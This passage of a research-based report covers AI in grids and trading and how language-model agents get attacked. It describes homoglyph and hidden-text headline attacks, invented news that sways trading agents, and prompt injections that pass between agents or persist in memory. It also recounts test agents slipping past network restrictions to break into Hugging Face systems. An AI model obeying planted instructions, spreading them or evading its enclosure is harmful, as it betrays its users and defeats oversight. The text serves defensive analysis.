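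Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a voltage-control agent called Grid Mind and tested it on a simulated 14-bus grid. Thayer and Overbye (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, tested agents on simulated grids with up to 500 buses and found that they did not consistently outperform conventional methods. At that time, people still did most of the voltage control on transmission grids. A survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the gap between Grid2Op's test cases and real grids as a significant challenge.

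Recent US plans mostly concern tools for operators. The Department of Energy is funding AI to support them in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* (AZoM) reports that one of the department's laboratories is working with Amazon to test tools that should "augment human oversight". PJM, which runs the transmission grid in much of the eastern US, held its first summit on applying AI to its work in October 2026, according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

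RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* says that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, though it doesn't say how much of this happens without approval. The report also describes a problem that requires no attacker. In RAND's simulations, the grid performed worse as more operators adopted AI, because the operators without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves.

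Several reinforcement-learning agents directly control a unit that removes acid gases at a Saudi gas plant, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. The engineers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in stages and left the plant's existing safety interlocks in place. A mistake on a transmission grid can spread across a country rather than affecting a single plant.

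### The attack on Polish energy plants

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers damaged equipment at energy sites across Poland. A month later, CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such incidents, published a report comparing the attacks to arson, because their only purpose was destruction. There is no sign that they involved a learned controller or falsified measurements.

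According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers reached at least 30 wind and solar farms through the substations that connect them to the grid. Each site had a combined firewall and remote-access gateway that was open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many of them.

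Inside the substations, the attackers looked for remote terminal units, the controllers that send readings to the grid company and receive its commands. Many still had the manufacturer's default password. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some units, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted all the files on others. In two cases they also disabled protective relays, which isolate electrical faults. They changed the addresses and passwords of communication equipment to delay repairs. A program did part of this work automatically, moving from one network address to the next.

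The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. With the access they had, the attackers could also have disrupted generation. CERT Polska says the Polish grid would have remained stable under that day's conditions even if all 30 farms had shut down.

The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They had stolen information from its network over many months and obtained administrators' accounts. Security software detected their file-destroying program when it began to alter decoy files, and stopped it on more than 100 computers. They also attacked a manufacturing company with a different program, part of which a language model had probably written. That part was meant to destroy files faster than overwriting them would, but it was slower.

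In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that the attackers had also gone through a wind farm to reach a smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. A mobile router connected the wind farm to a grid company's private network, which used SIM cards and was separate from the public internet. Any device on the network could contact any other, and the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. They explored the plant's systems for a week.

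On the morning of 29 December, the attackers switched three industrial controllers to "stop" and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The staff restored the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. At first the plant blamed the shutdown on a mistake by contractors doing maintenance. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day.

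CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way. But the weakness was common in Poland and, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), probably exists in many other countries. The agency recommends treating such a network as no more trustworthy than the internet, in line with the general advice for operational technology.

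### Which defences should come first

The attackers in Poland didn't need to know the grid's measurement matrix *H* or understand a neural network. Adversarial training would not have hindered them, but new passwords, a second login step and a network that kept the sites apart would have blocked much of what they did. A grid company with a limited budget should start with those three measures.

These measures would also make false data injection harder. The remote terminal units that the attackers destroyed also report readings to the grid company. Someone who can replace a unit's software could probably make it send false readings instead of disabling it. To pass the residual test, the attacker would still need a consistent set of meters and an up-to-date *H*, and access to 30 farms might not provide either.

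The known attacks are cruder than falsifying measurements and easier to notice, because a controller that restarts endlessly is obvious while a well-designed false reading triggers no alarm. Staff at the smaller heat plant nearly overlooked even a sabotaged turbine. Investigators would find it much harder to recognise an attack that left every device working and every reading consistent, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

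Protecting a basic set of meters is therefore a sensible second step for most grid companies, since it helps both human operators and automatic controllers. Adversarial training can wait while agents only give advice, but it becomes urgent when a company plans to let an agent act without approval. The company should then also test the agent with false readings that pass the residual test, which most published experiments have not done.

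## Trading programs that act on false news

False news can be easier to pass off than false grid readings, which have to agree with the other meters. For the first few minutes, readers may have nothing to check the news against. Some trading programs buy or sell within those minutes, and a growing number use language models to read the news. In April 2013 share prices fell sharply after a single false tweet. In recent experiments, researchers have changed language models' trades by altering or inventing headlines. Exchanges can slow a crash by pausing trading, even before anyone knows whether the news is true.

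### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

Hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies thousands of other outlets. The takeover followed phishing attempts on AP's network, and hackers who supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility, according to eWeek's *AP News Service Hacked, Fake Tweet Says White House Attacked*.

At 1:07 p.m. in New York, the Associated Press's (AP) hacked Twitter account reported two explosions at the White House and said that President Barack Obama was injured. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly losing $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). Oil prices also fell, and traders moved money into US government bonds (Associated Press, 2013). AP announced at 1:12 that the tweet was false, and the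 White House also denied it. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Share prices quickly recovered. Newsday (2013) reported that the index fell and recovered in about five seconds, which conflicts with Reuters' market data.

There is good evidence for the price movements but much less for the role of trading programs. The Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automatic trading for both the fall and the rebound. Daniel Gallagher of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, said he couldn't yet tell what the facts were. Wang and Saxena write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that prices fell because automated systems acted on one unverified headline, but they acknowledge in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) that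 they know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. Three minutes is also long enough for a person to read a tweet and sell. Some people and programs probably sold because of the tweet, and other programs because prices were falling.

### How selling causes more selling

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly such a fall can accelerate, even without false news. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced it to a mutual fund company's program that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold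 faster, although few buyers were holding on to the contracts.

As the futures fell, other traders sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In under five minutes, the E-mini fell about 5% and a fund that tracks the same index fell about 6%, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, then lowered their bids, offered to trade fewer shares or withdrew.

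A false report could set off the same feedback. Programs that read the news would sell first, and the lower price would prompt other programs to sell, including those that never received the report. As market makers withdrew, each further sale would move the price more. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, selling 300 shares of a $100 stock lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by up to 60 cents when prices are swinging widely.

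### Altered headlines that look normal

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov changed headlines in ways a person would not notice. Their trading program combined a neural network's price forecasts with a language model's rating of each headline as good or bad for a company. In a back-test, which replays a trading strategy on historical prices, the program earned 19.2% on ten large US stocks over 14 months from February 2024.

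One attack replaced letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, then failed to match 99% of the headlines to the right company. The other attack added the words "losses and layoffs" in web code that a browser doesn't display. FinBERT's judgement then switched between positive and negative for 66% of headlines.

Each test altered the headlines about one stock on one day. The look-alike letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden words by 3.2. The largest reduction was 17.7 points, almost the whole profit, but one attack increased the return by 4.6 points. A changed trade affects how much money is available for later ones, so the result of any single attack depends partly on luck, and the averages are more informative than the worst case.

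Some models resisted the attack much better than others. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the look-alike letters changed the return by only 0.5 points on average. But without an attack, o3 earned 16.8%, while the most profitable model, which was much more vulnerable, earned 19.5%.

The researchers also wrote a filter that turned the Cyrillic letters back into Latin ones. It stopped every attack of that type and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could get around it with other symbols, such as a vertical bar in place of the "l" in "Google". Three of the four common web-scraping tools the researchers checked don't remove hidden text, which needs a separate filter. In their survey of 27 finance professionals, 24 considered it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade.

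### Invented news in plain sight

False news can change a trading program's decisions even when it contains no hidden instructions. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave invented reports to a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The reports changed its decisions about 15 US stocks in 62% of runs, while prompt injection succeeded in only 14%. Two reports worked every time. One said the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other said its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

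A person would see these reports but might not realise they were false. A careful trader could look for a second source, whereas the agent seemed to rely on the report's wording. Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest report cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, although this test covered only one stock. Adding up to 240 other headlines didn't weaken the attack.

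An attack counted as a success if it changed the trade, even if the new trade made money. In a two-month back-test of six stocks, repeated false good news left the agent's $10,000 account an average of $1,309 better off, because most of the stocks rose. Repeated false bad news cost it $309. The attacker could control the trade but not whether it made money. To profit, the attacker could sell the stock short, borrowing shares and selling them before publishing bad news, then buying them back later, ideally at a lower price.

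Larger models were only a partial defence. The two strongest false reports still changed 93% of decisions by GPT-4o and 43% by GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, ignored a set of false reports when the researchers labelled them as adversarial, but the same reports changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. A test that labels the attack can therefore overstate how safe a model is.

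Dividing the work among several agents helped only in some arrangements. In a comparison on eight stocks, the attacks changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. When three analysts reported to an aggregator, which combined their views for a trader, the rate fell to 9%. When the analysts debated first, which could turn one false report into an apparent consensus, the rate was 74%.

*TradeTrap* (2025) also found that an agent's design affects how much false news harms its performance. Coordinated false news reduced one agent's Calmar ratio, which compares its return with its largest loss, from 59.91 to 17.59. A second agent, which followed a more fixed procedure, was much less affected. Because false news still influenced the second agent's decisions, the paper attributes the smaller effect to limits on what that agent could do.

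### What a back-test can't show

The historical prices in a back-test stay the same whether one agent sells or 10,000 do, so the test can't show one agent's sales causing another's. The prices also come from a market in which nobody saw the false headline. In a live market, other traders might react to it, or AP might correct it minutes later. Back-tests can therefore measure how false news changes one account's trades, but not whether it would crash the market.

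A back-test can also give an agent information from the future. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes tests that match news to prices by date alone, so an agent that trades when the market closes can read headlines from later that evening. In the paper's own test, which avoided this problem, agents with no news or with another company's news did no worse than agents with the right news. But Rizvani and colleagues found that adding news raised their program's return from 7.9% to 19.2%. If the newer result holds more widely, some owners could remove news from their agents' inputs and lose little.

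Language models may also recall past events that are used to test them. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena showed the 2013 tweet to three recent models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Obama, and most of its other replies identified the tweet as a hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the name was changed to "the President". DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of cases with the changed wording. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held its shares and usually asked for confirmation, but it sold in 77% of cases after an invented report of an SEC investigation.

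### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which orders did move the price. Hundreds of agents each held 300 shares of the same stock, made a decision every four minutes, and traded as the real models had in the earlier tests. Other traders bought when the price fell below the stock's true value of $100.

The researchers released the false report about an SEC investigation and counted a price drop of at least 5% as a crash. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300. The agents sold all their holdings within four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy. In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

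These numbers are for a thinly traded stock, and they depend on timing. When each agent made decisions on its own schedule, one to ten minutes apart, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash every time. Those 1,500 equal about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though nobody has shown that so many would trade the same stock in the same way.

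### Trading halts and price bands

One of the two main brakes on US exchanges is a market-wide halt, which stops all share trading. A fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 2013 fall was less than 1%, far too small to trigger a halt.

Price bands apply to individual stocks. For a large stock with an average price of $100 over the past five minutes, they work as follows:

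1. The exchange sets limits 5% below and above the average, at $95 and $105.
2. Nobody can trade outside those limits, so an order to sell at $94 can't go through.
3. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

The pause gives people time to check the news and buyers time to return. In 2010 a similar mechanism stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs that market, says the pause let traders enter new orders and led to the recovery. CME was defending its own system, but SIFMA's timeline also shows the E-mini stabilising after the pause.

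Price bands can miss a steady fall because the average falls too. If a stock drops evenly from $100 to $92.50 over five minutes, its average is $96.25 and the lower limit is about $91.44, so trading continues despite the 7.5% loss. Something similar happened in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where the false report didn't cause a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The bands worked better in a faster crash that began with a large outside sale, reducing the fall from 17.3% to 12.9% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

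Halts can have side effects. After the E-mini pause in 2010, the disruption continued in the stock market, where market makers' systems paused and some firms withdrew. CME responded by calling for the same price limits in all related markets. A halt can also encourage people to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they ended trading early on two days. Its securities regulator acknowledged that some investors had sold sooner because the limits were approaching.

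A broker could stop an agent without closing the whole market. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. With 400 agents, it reduced the average fall after the false report from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The rule also froze orders unnecessarily, an average of 0.6 times per calm hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents, which traded more.

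Selling an agent's shares has a very different effect from stopping the agent. When the simulated agents used stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a set loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because each wave of sales triggered the next. Stop-loss orders that protect an individual investor can cause a cascading failure when many investors use them.

### Regulators and shared models

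If many firms use the same model, a report that fools it could make all their trading programs fail in the same way at once, which is called a common-mode failure. Bank of England officials agree that this is possible but have expressed different levels of urgency. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). In June 2026 deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned of a "market meltdown" if trading agents all reacted alike, and said new rules might be necessary, according to *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (The Next Web, 2026).

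The two statements are compatible because Hall was describing the present and Breeden a possible future. AI use had also spread in the meantime. *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the Bank warned in April that firms were deploying AI in trading. Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected the accusation and said the Bank was simulating herding, in which many traders make the same move, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

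AI might also make traders less alike. Similar models and data could lead firms to take similar positions, but more personalised strategies could reduce herding, according to a Bank policy paper described in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. Wang and Saxena's simulation gives some support to each view. Mixing three companies' models made little difference, and 200 agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Giving DeepSeek agents five investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, reduced the rate to 4%, but with 400 agents the market crashed every time.

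Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about correlated trading by AI agents in June 2026. An SEC rule already requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders. These controls can contain one malfunctioning program. But if hundreds of customers' agents each placed an order for 300 shares of the same stock within four minutes, all buying or all selling, the individual orders would rarely exceed a broker's limit.

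## Language-model agents that pass on planted instructions

An attacker who can give an agent false information can also give it instructions. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a database entry that the agent reads. The instruction can then spread from one agent to another, because agents increasingly read one another's output. Developers have trained models to resist these attacks, and the best models now resist most of them. Many security researchers still argue that training will never be enough, and that fixed rules outside the model must limit what an agent can do.

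### How an agent turns text into actions

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, which runs a loop:

1. The software gathers everything the model needs into one long text, the context. This includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and messages from other agents.
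2. The model continues the text with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to search a mailbox.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer text and produces the next step, until the task is finished.

Conventional computers keep instructions and data apart. A processor can mark areas of memory so that nothing stored there runs as code, and a database can receive a command separately from the values a user types in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, points out that language models have no such boundary. The user's request and a stranger's email enter the model as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can put labels around the email and train the model to treat labelled text as data, but this only makes the model less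 likely to follow instructions in the email.

An agent that ignored every instruction in the material it reads would be much less useful. Agents learn how to use a tool by reading its documentation, which somebody else wrote. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares this to programs that load new code while running, which computer scientists still find difficult to secure.

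### The confused deputy

An email recipient's agent can often open files that the sender can't. Security researchers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its access on their behalf. Computer scientist Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory. When a user told it to save its output under the billing file's name, it overwrote billing records that the user had no right to change.

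*Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an attack that researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. They connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and to a rogue tool that claimed to supply a random fact of the day. The rogue tool later added instructions about WhatsApp to its own description. The agent read the description and sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. The rogue tool never had access to WhatsApp, and approval prompts didn't help because the user had already approved the genuine tool.

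### How an instruction moves from agent to agent

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, followed a planted instruction through a group of three agents. One could query a database, one could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator divided the work between them. The user asked the group to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

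The database agent returned the records, including the planted text. The orchestrator included a summary of them in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and to the outside address. No single agent could both read the database and send email, but the instruction passed from the database agent to the notification agent. All three agents ran a defence that works well for a single agent.

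An instruction can spread much further if it also tells each agent to repeat it. If *k* other agents read each agent's output, and a fraction *q* of them follow the instruction and pass it on, each compromised agent compromises *kq* others on average. With 20 readers and a 4% success rate, *kq* is 0.8, and the instruction stops spreading after reaching about five agents on average. With a 10% success rate, *kq* is 2, so the number of newly compromised agents doubles at each step and passes 1,000 at the tenth, if enough uncompromised agents remain.

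In 2024, researchers first demonstrated planted instructions that language-model agents pass on. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, showed that self-copying text could spread through applications built on language models. Prompt Infection showed the same for agents that message one another, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) recounts.

More recent experiments involve instructions that survive the end of a conversation. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a compromised agent sends another agent several messages that get it to save the planted instruction in a file its software loads at the start of every session. The second agent then treats the instruction as part of its configuration and passes it on. The attacker can later change the instruction without compromising the second agent again. The attack works because the agent can't distinguish between instructions from its owner, the system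 and a stranger in a shared channel.

Planted instructions can spread between agents that don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants with separate, private memories. The compromise moves between them only through files that their users create and share, so blocking messages between agents would not stop it.

Some models resist this kind of spread. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), adding a warning about self-spreading instructions to an agent's standing instructions gave the agent some protection. Claude Sonnet and Anthropic's stronger models generally behaved as if they had the warning even when they didn't. Text stopped spreading if it didn't clearly tell agents to pass it on. However, the researchers think an attack might still work if it first got the model to ignore its standing instructions.

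### Attacks outside the laboratory

Evidence of real attacks comes mostly from security companies, which have a commercial interest in the problem. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point detected about five times as many indirect prompt injections in May 2026 as in March. The May detections made up nearly 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

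In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a Check Point director described a company that used agents to search its security logs for signs of intruders. Attackers told an agent not to record activity from a certain address for ten minutes by putting the instruction in a free-text field that web browsers send with each request. The agent obeyed, and a later message told it to resume normal work. The attackers could do this without breaking into the logging system because it was built to read text from outsiders.

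Attackers also distribute instructions through the add-ons that agents use. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. The company found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the tool servers it had flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged "skills", which are packages of instructions for agents. These are percentages of suspicious components, so they don't show how common the problem is among all components.

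According to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory still come mainly from researchers. Their demonstrations are frequent. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes four teams that each broke agents in a different way within ten days in July 2026.

### How well trained models resist

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks and reward it for ignoring the planted instructions. Every product that uses the model then has the protection built in. A trained model can also make judgements that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether a document is sensitive.

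Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) reports results from a benchmark that allows attackers up to 15 tries. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, compared with 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate against the previous Opus model, Opus 4.8, was 5.5%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

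The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser. Safeguards outside the model may partly explain this result. Opus 4.8's browser agent followed planted instructions in 31.5% of attempts without such safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*.

A newer paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), tested a more persistent attacker, a group of 16 agents that shared notes and learned from failed attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows how often they succeeded when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models.

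| Target model | Success within 150 tries | Success within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

These figures are for the models alone, because the researchers switched off Google's other defences. The requested actions were mostly harmless, so refusing harmful requests wasn't enough to block the attacks. The results also depended heavily on the attacker. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacking agents, they almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, even with 150 tries. A model that resists current attackers may therefore still be vulnerable to stronger ones next year.

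Training agents on more attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that doing so left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

### Why a low success rate isn't low enough

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

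1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each independent attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes *n* = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that total risk below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000. Often, the attacker only has to send another email to try again.

The formula is only a guide because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Attacks probably fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others, so repeating them raises the success rate less than the formula suggests.

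An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who repeats similar attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), automated attackers tried to extract secrets from models over up to 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have found no problem with them.

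The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a similar point about an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. Even if future attacks resembled those 6,000, an assistant that failed to stop one attack in 2,000 would still have about a 5% chance of withstanding them all.

An attacker can also get many tries from a single page if many agents read it, and even agents built on different models can share weaknesses. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so one well-made instruction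 could cause a common-mode failure across several companies' agents.

Training helps more against self-spreading instructions. Reducing *q* from 10% to 4% in the earlier example stops the outbreak from growing, though it doesn't protect every agent.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The model may request any action, but a separate component, the reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before anything happens. The reference monitor, the policy and the systems that isolate the agent form the trusted part of the design. The paper sets out five principles:

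- **Least privilege:** each component gets only the access its present task needs.
- **Tamper resistance:** nothing the agent reads or does can alter the trusted part.
- **Complete mediation:** every request goes through the check, with no way around it.
- **Secure information flow:** private data can't reach places where the policy forbids it, even through several permitted steps.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people who approve things they don't understand or configure them badly.

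The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. All eleven broke the rule on information flow, and three of them show how the other principles would have helped.

A web page planted an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker, hidden in the address of an invisible image. Tamper resistance would have kept outside text from changing the memory. A rule on information flow would have stopped the app from sending conversations to an unknown server.

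In the second, a code file contained hidden instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through a network-testing command. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many risky commands, but this one was on its list of safe exceptions. The approval system worked as configured, but the policy was wrong to exempt the command. Under least privilege, the agent would not have had unrestricted use of a network command it didn't need.

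In the third case, Amp, another programming agent, received a planted instruction to edit its own settings file. The agent could add commands to the list of those that ran automatically, and then run them. The remedy is to make the settings file tamper-resistant, so that the agent can't change it.

These explanations were written after the attacks, and it is easier to write a rule against a known attack than against the next one. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* offers more direct evidence. A filter outside the model checked its output and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. But keeping secrets out of the output is a fairly simple task. An agent that handles email and files needs a policy that changes with each request, and the paper on systems security acknowledges that nobody has a reliable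 way to turn a request in ordinary language into such a policy.

Another objection is that a capable agent will find a way out of any enclosure. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared software-download service to get around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper replies that the enclosure was incomplete because the service could make unchecked internet requests. This diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how difficult complete mediation is, even for a leading AI company.

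The two approaches are compatible. The paper accepts that a resistant model reduces the burden on the other defences, and Kurakin and colleagues, who work on Google's models, conclude that defenders shouldn't rely on training alone. The disagreement is about what to do when the model is the only defence against an attack that could cause serious damage. The repeated-attempt figures support those who would not allow that arrangement.

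### A design that separates control from data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the material the tools return. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores what the tools return without showing it to the planner.
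3. If a step requires reading, such as summarising an email, a second model does it. This model has no tools, so a planted instruction can change the summary but can't send anything.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks the policy.

This protects a single agent, but it failed in the job-applicant example. The planted text never reached the orchestrator's planner. However, the planner's program put the summary into a request to the notification agent, whose planner treated it as a user's instruction. The researchers' improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

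They tested both versions on five language models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence. A better reason for confidence in the defences is that the planner never receives the attacker's text, although the interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies between pieces of data.

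On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, the protection CaMeL provides reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by less than one more. Most failures occurred because the planner had to choose all the steps before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step when it found something unexpected.

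CaMeL also doesn't detect false data. If a plan says to open a valve when the pressure is high, a false reading can still open it. The policy checks in step 4 can limit the damage. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL without these checks, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

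### Whether the delay is tolerable

In tests reported in *ActGuard* (2026), an undefended agent took 53.5 seconds per task and one using CaMeL took 212. Under attack, the undefended agent completed about 35% of tasks and the CaMeL agent completed none. Peters-Gill and colleagues found much better results for CaMeL on different tasks and models. *CapLite* (2026) measured token use, which largely determines the price, and found that CaMeL raised it from 28,000 to 93,700 tokens per task. *AttriGuard* (2026) found an even larger slowdown than *ActGuard*, of 10 to 100 times. All three papers promote defences that compete with CaMeL.

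CaMeL's 212-second delay makes it too slow for any loop that must act within seconds. Removing the defence wouldn't solve the problem, because an undefended agent in *AgentSentry* (2026) still took about 17 seconds for an ordinary task. By comparison, pilots have five seconds to respond to a collision warning, and the Spanish grid separated from its neighbours 24 seconds after the first loss of generation. CaMeL's delay may be acceptable for slower work. It would take up about 70% of the interval in a grid simulation that makes a decision every five minutes, and would hardly matter for voltage settings that change once an hour.

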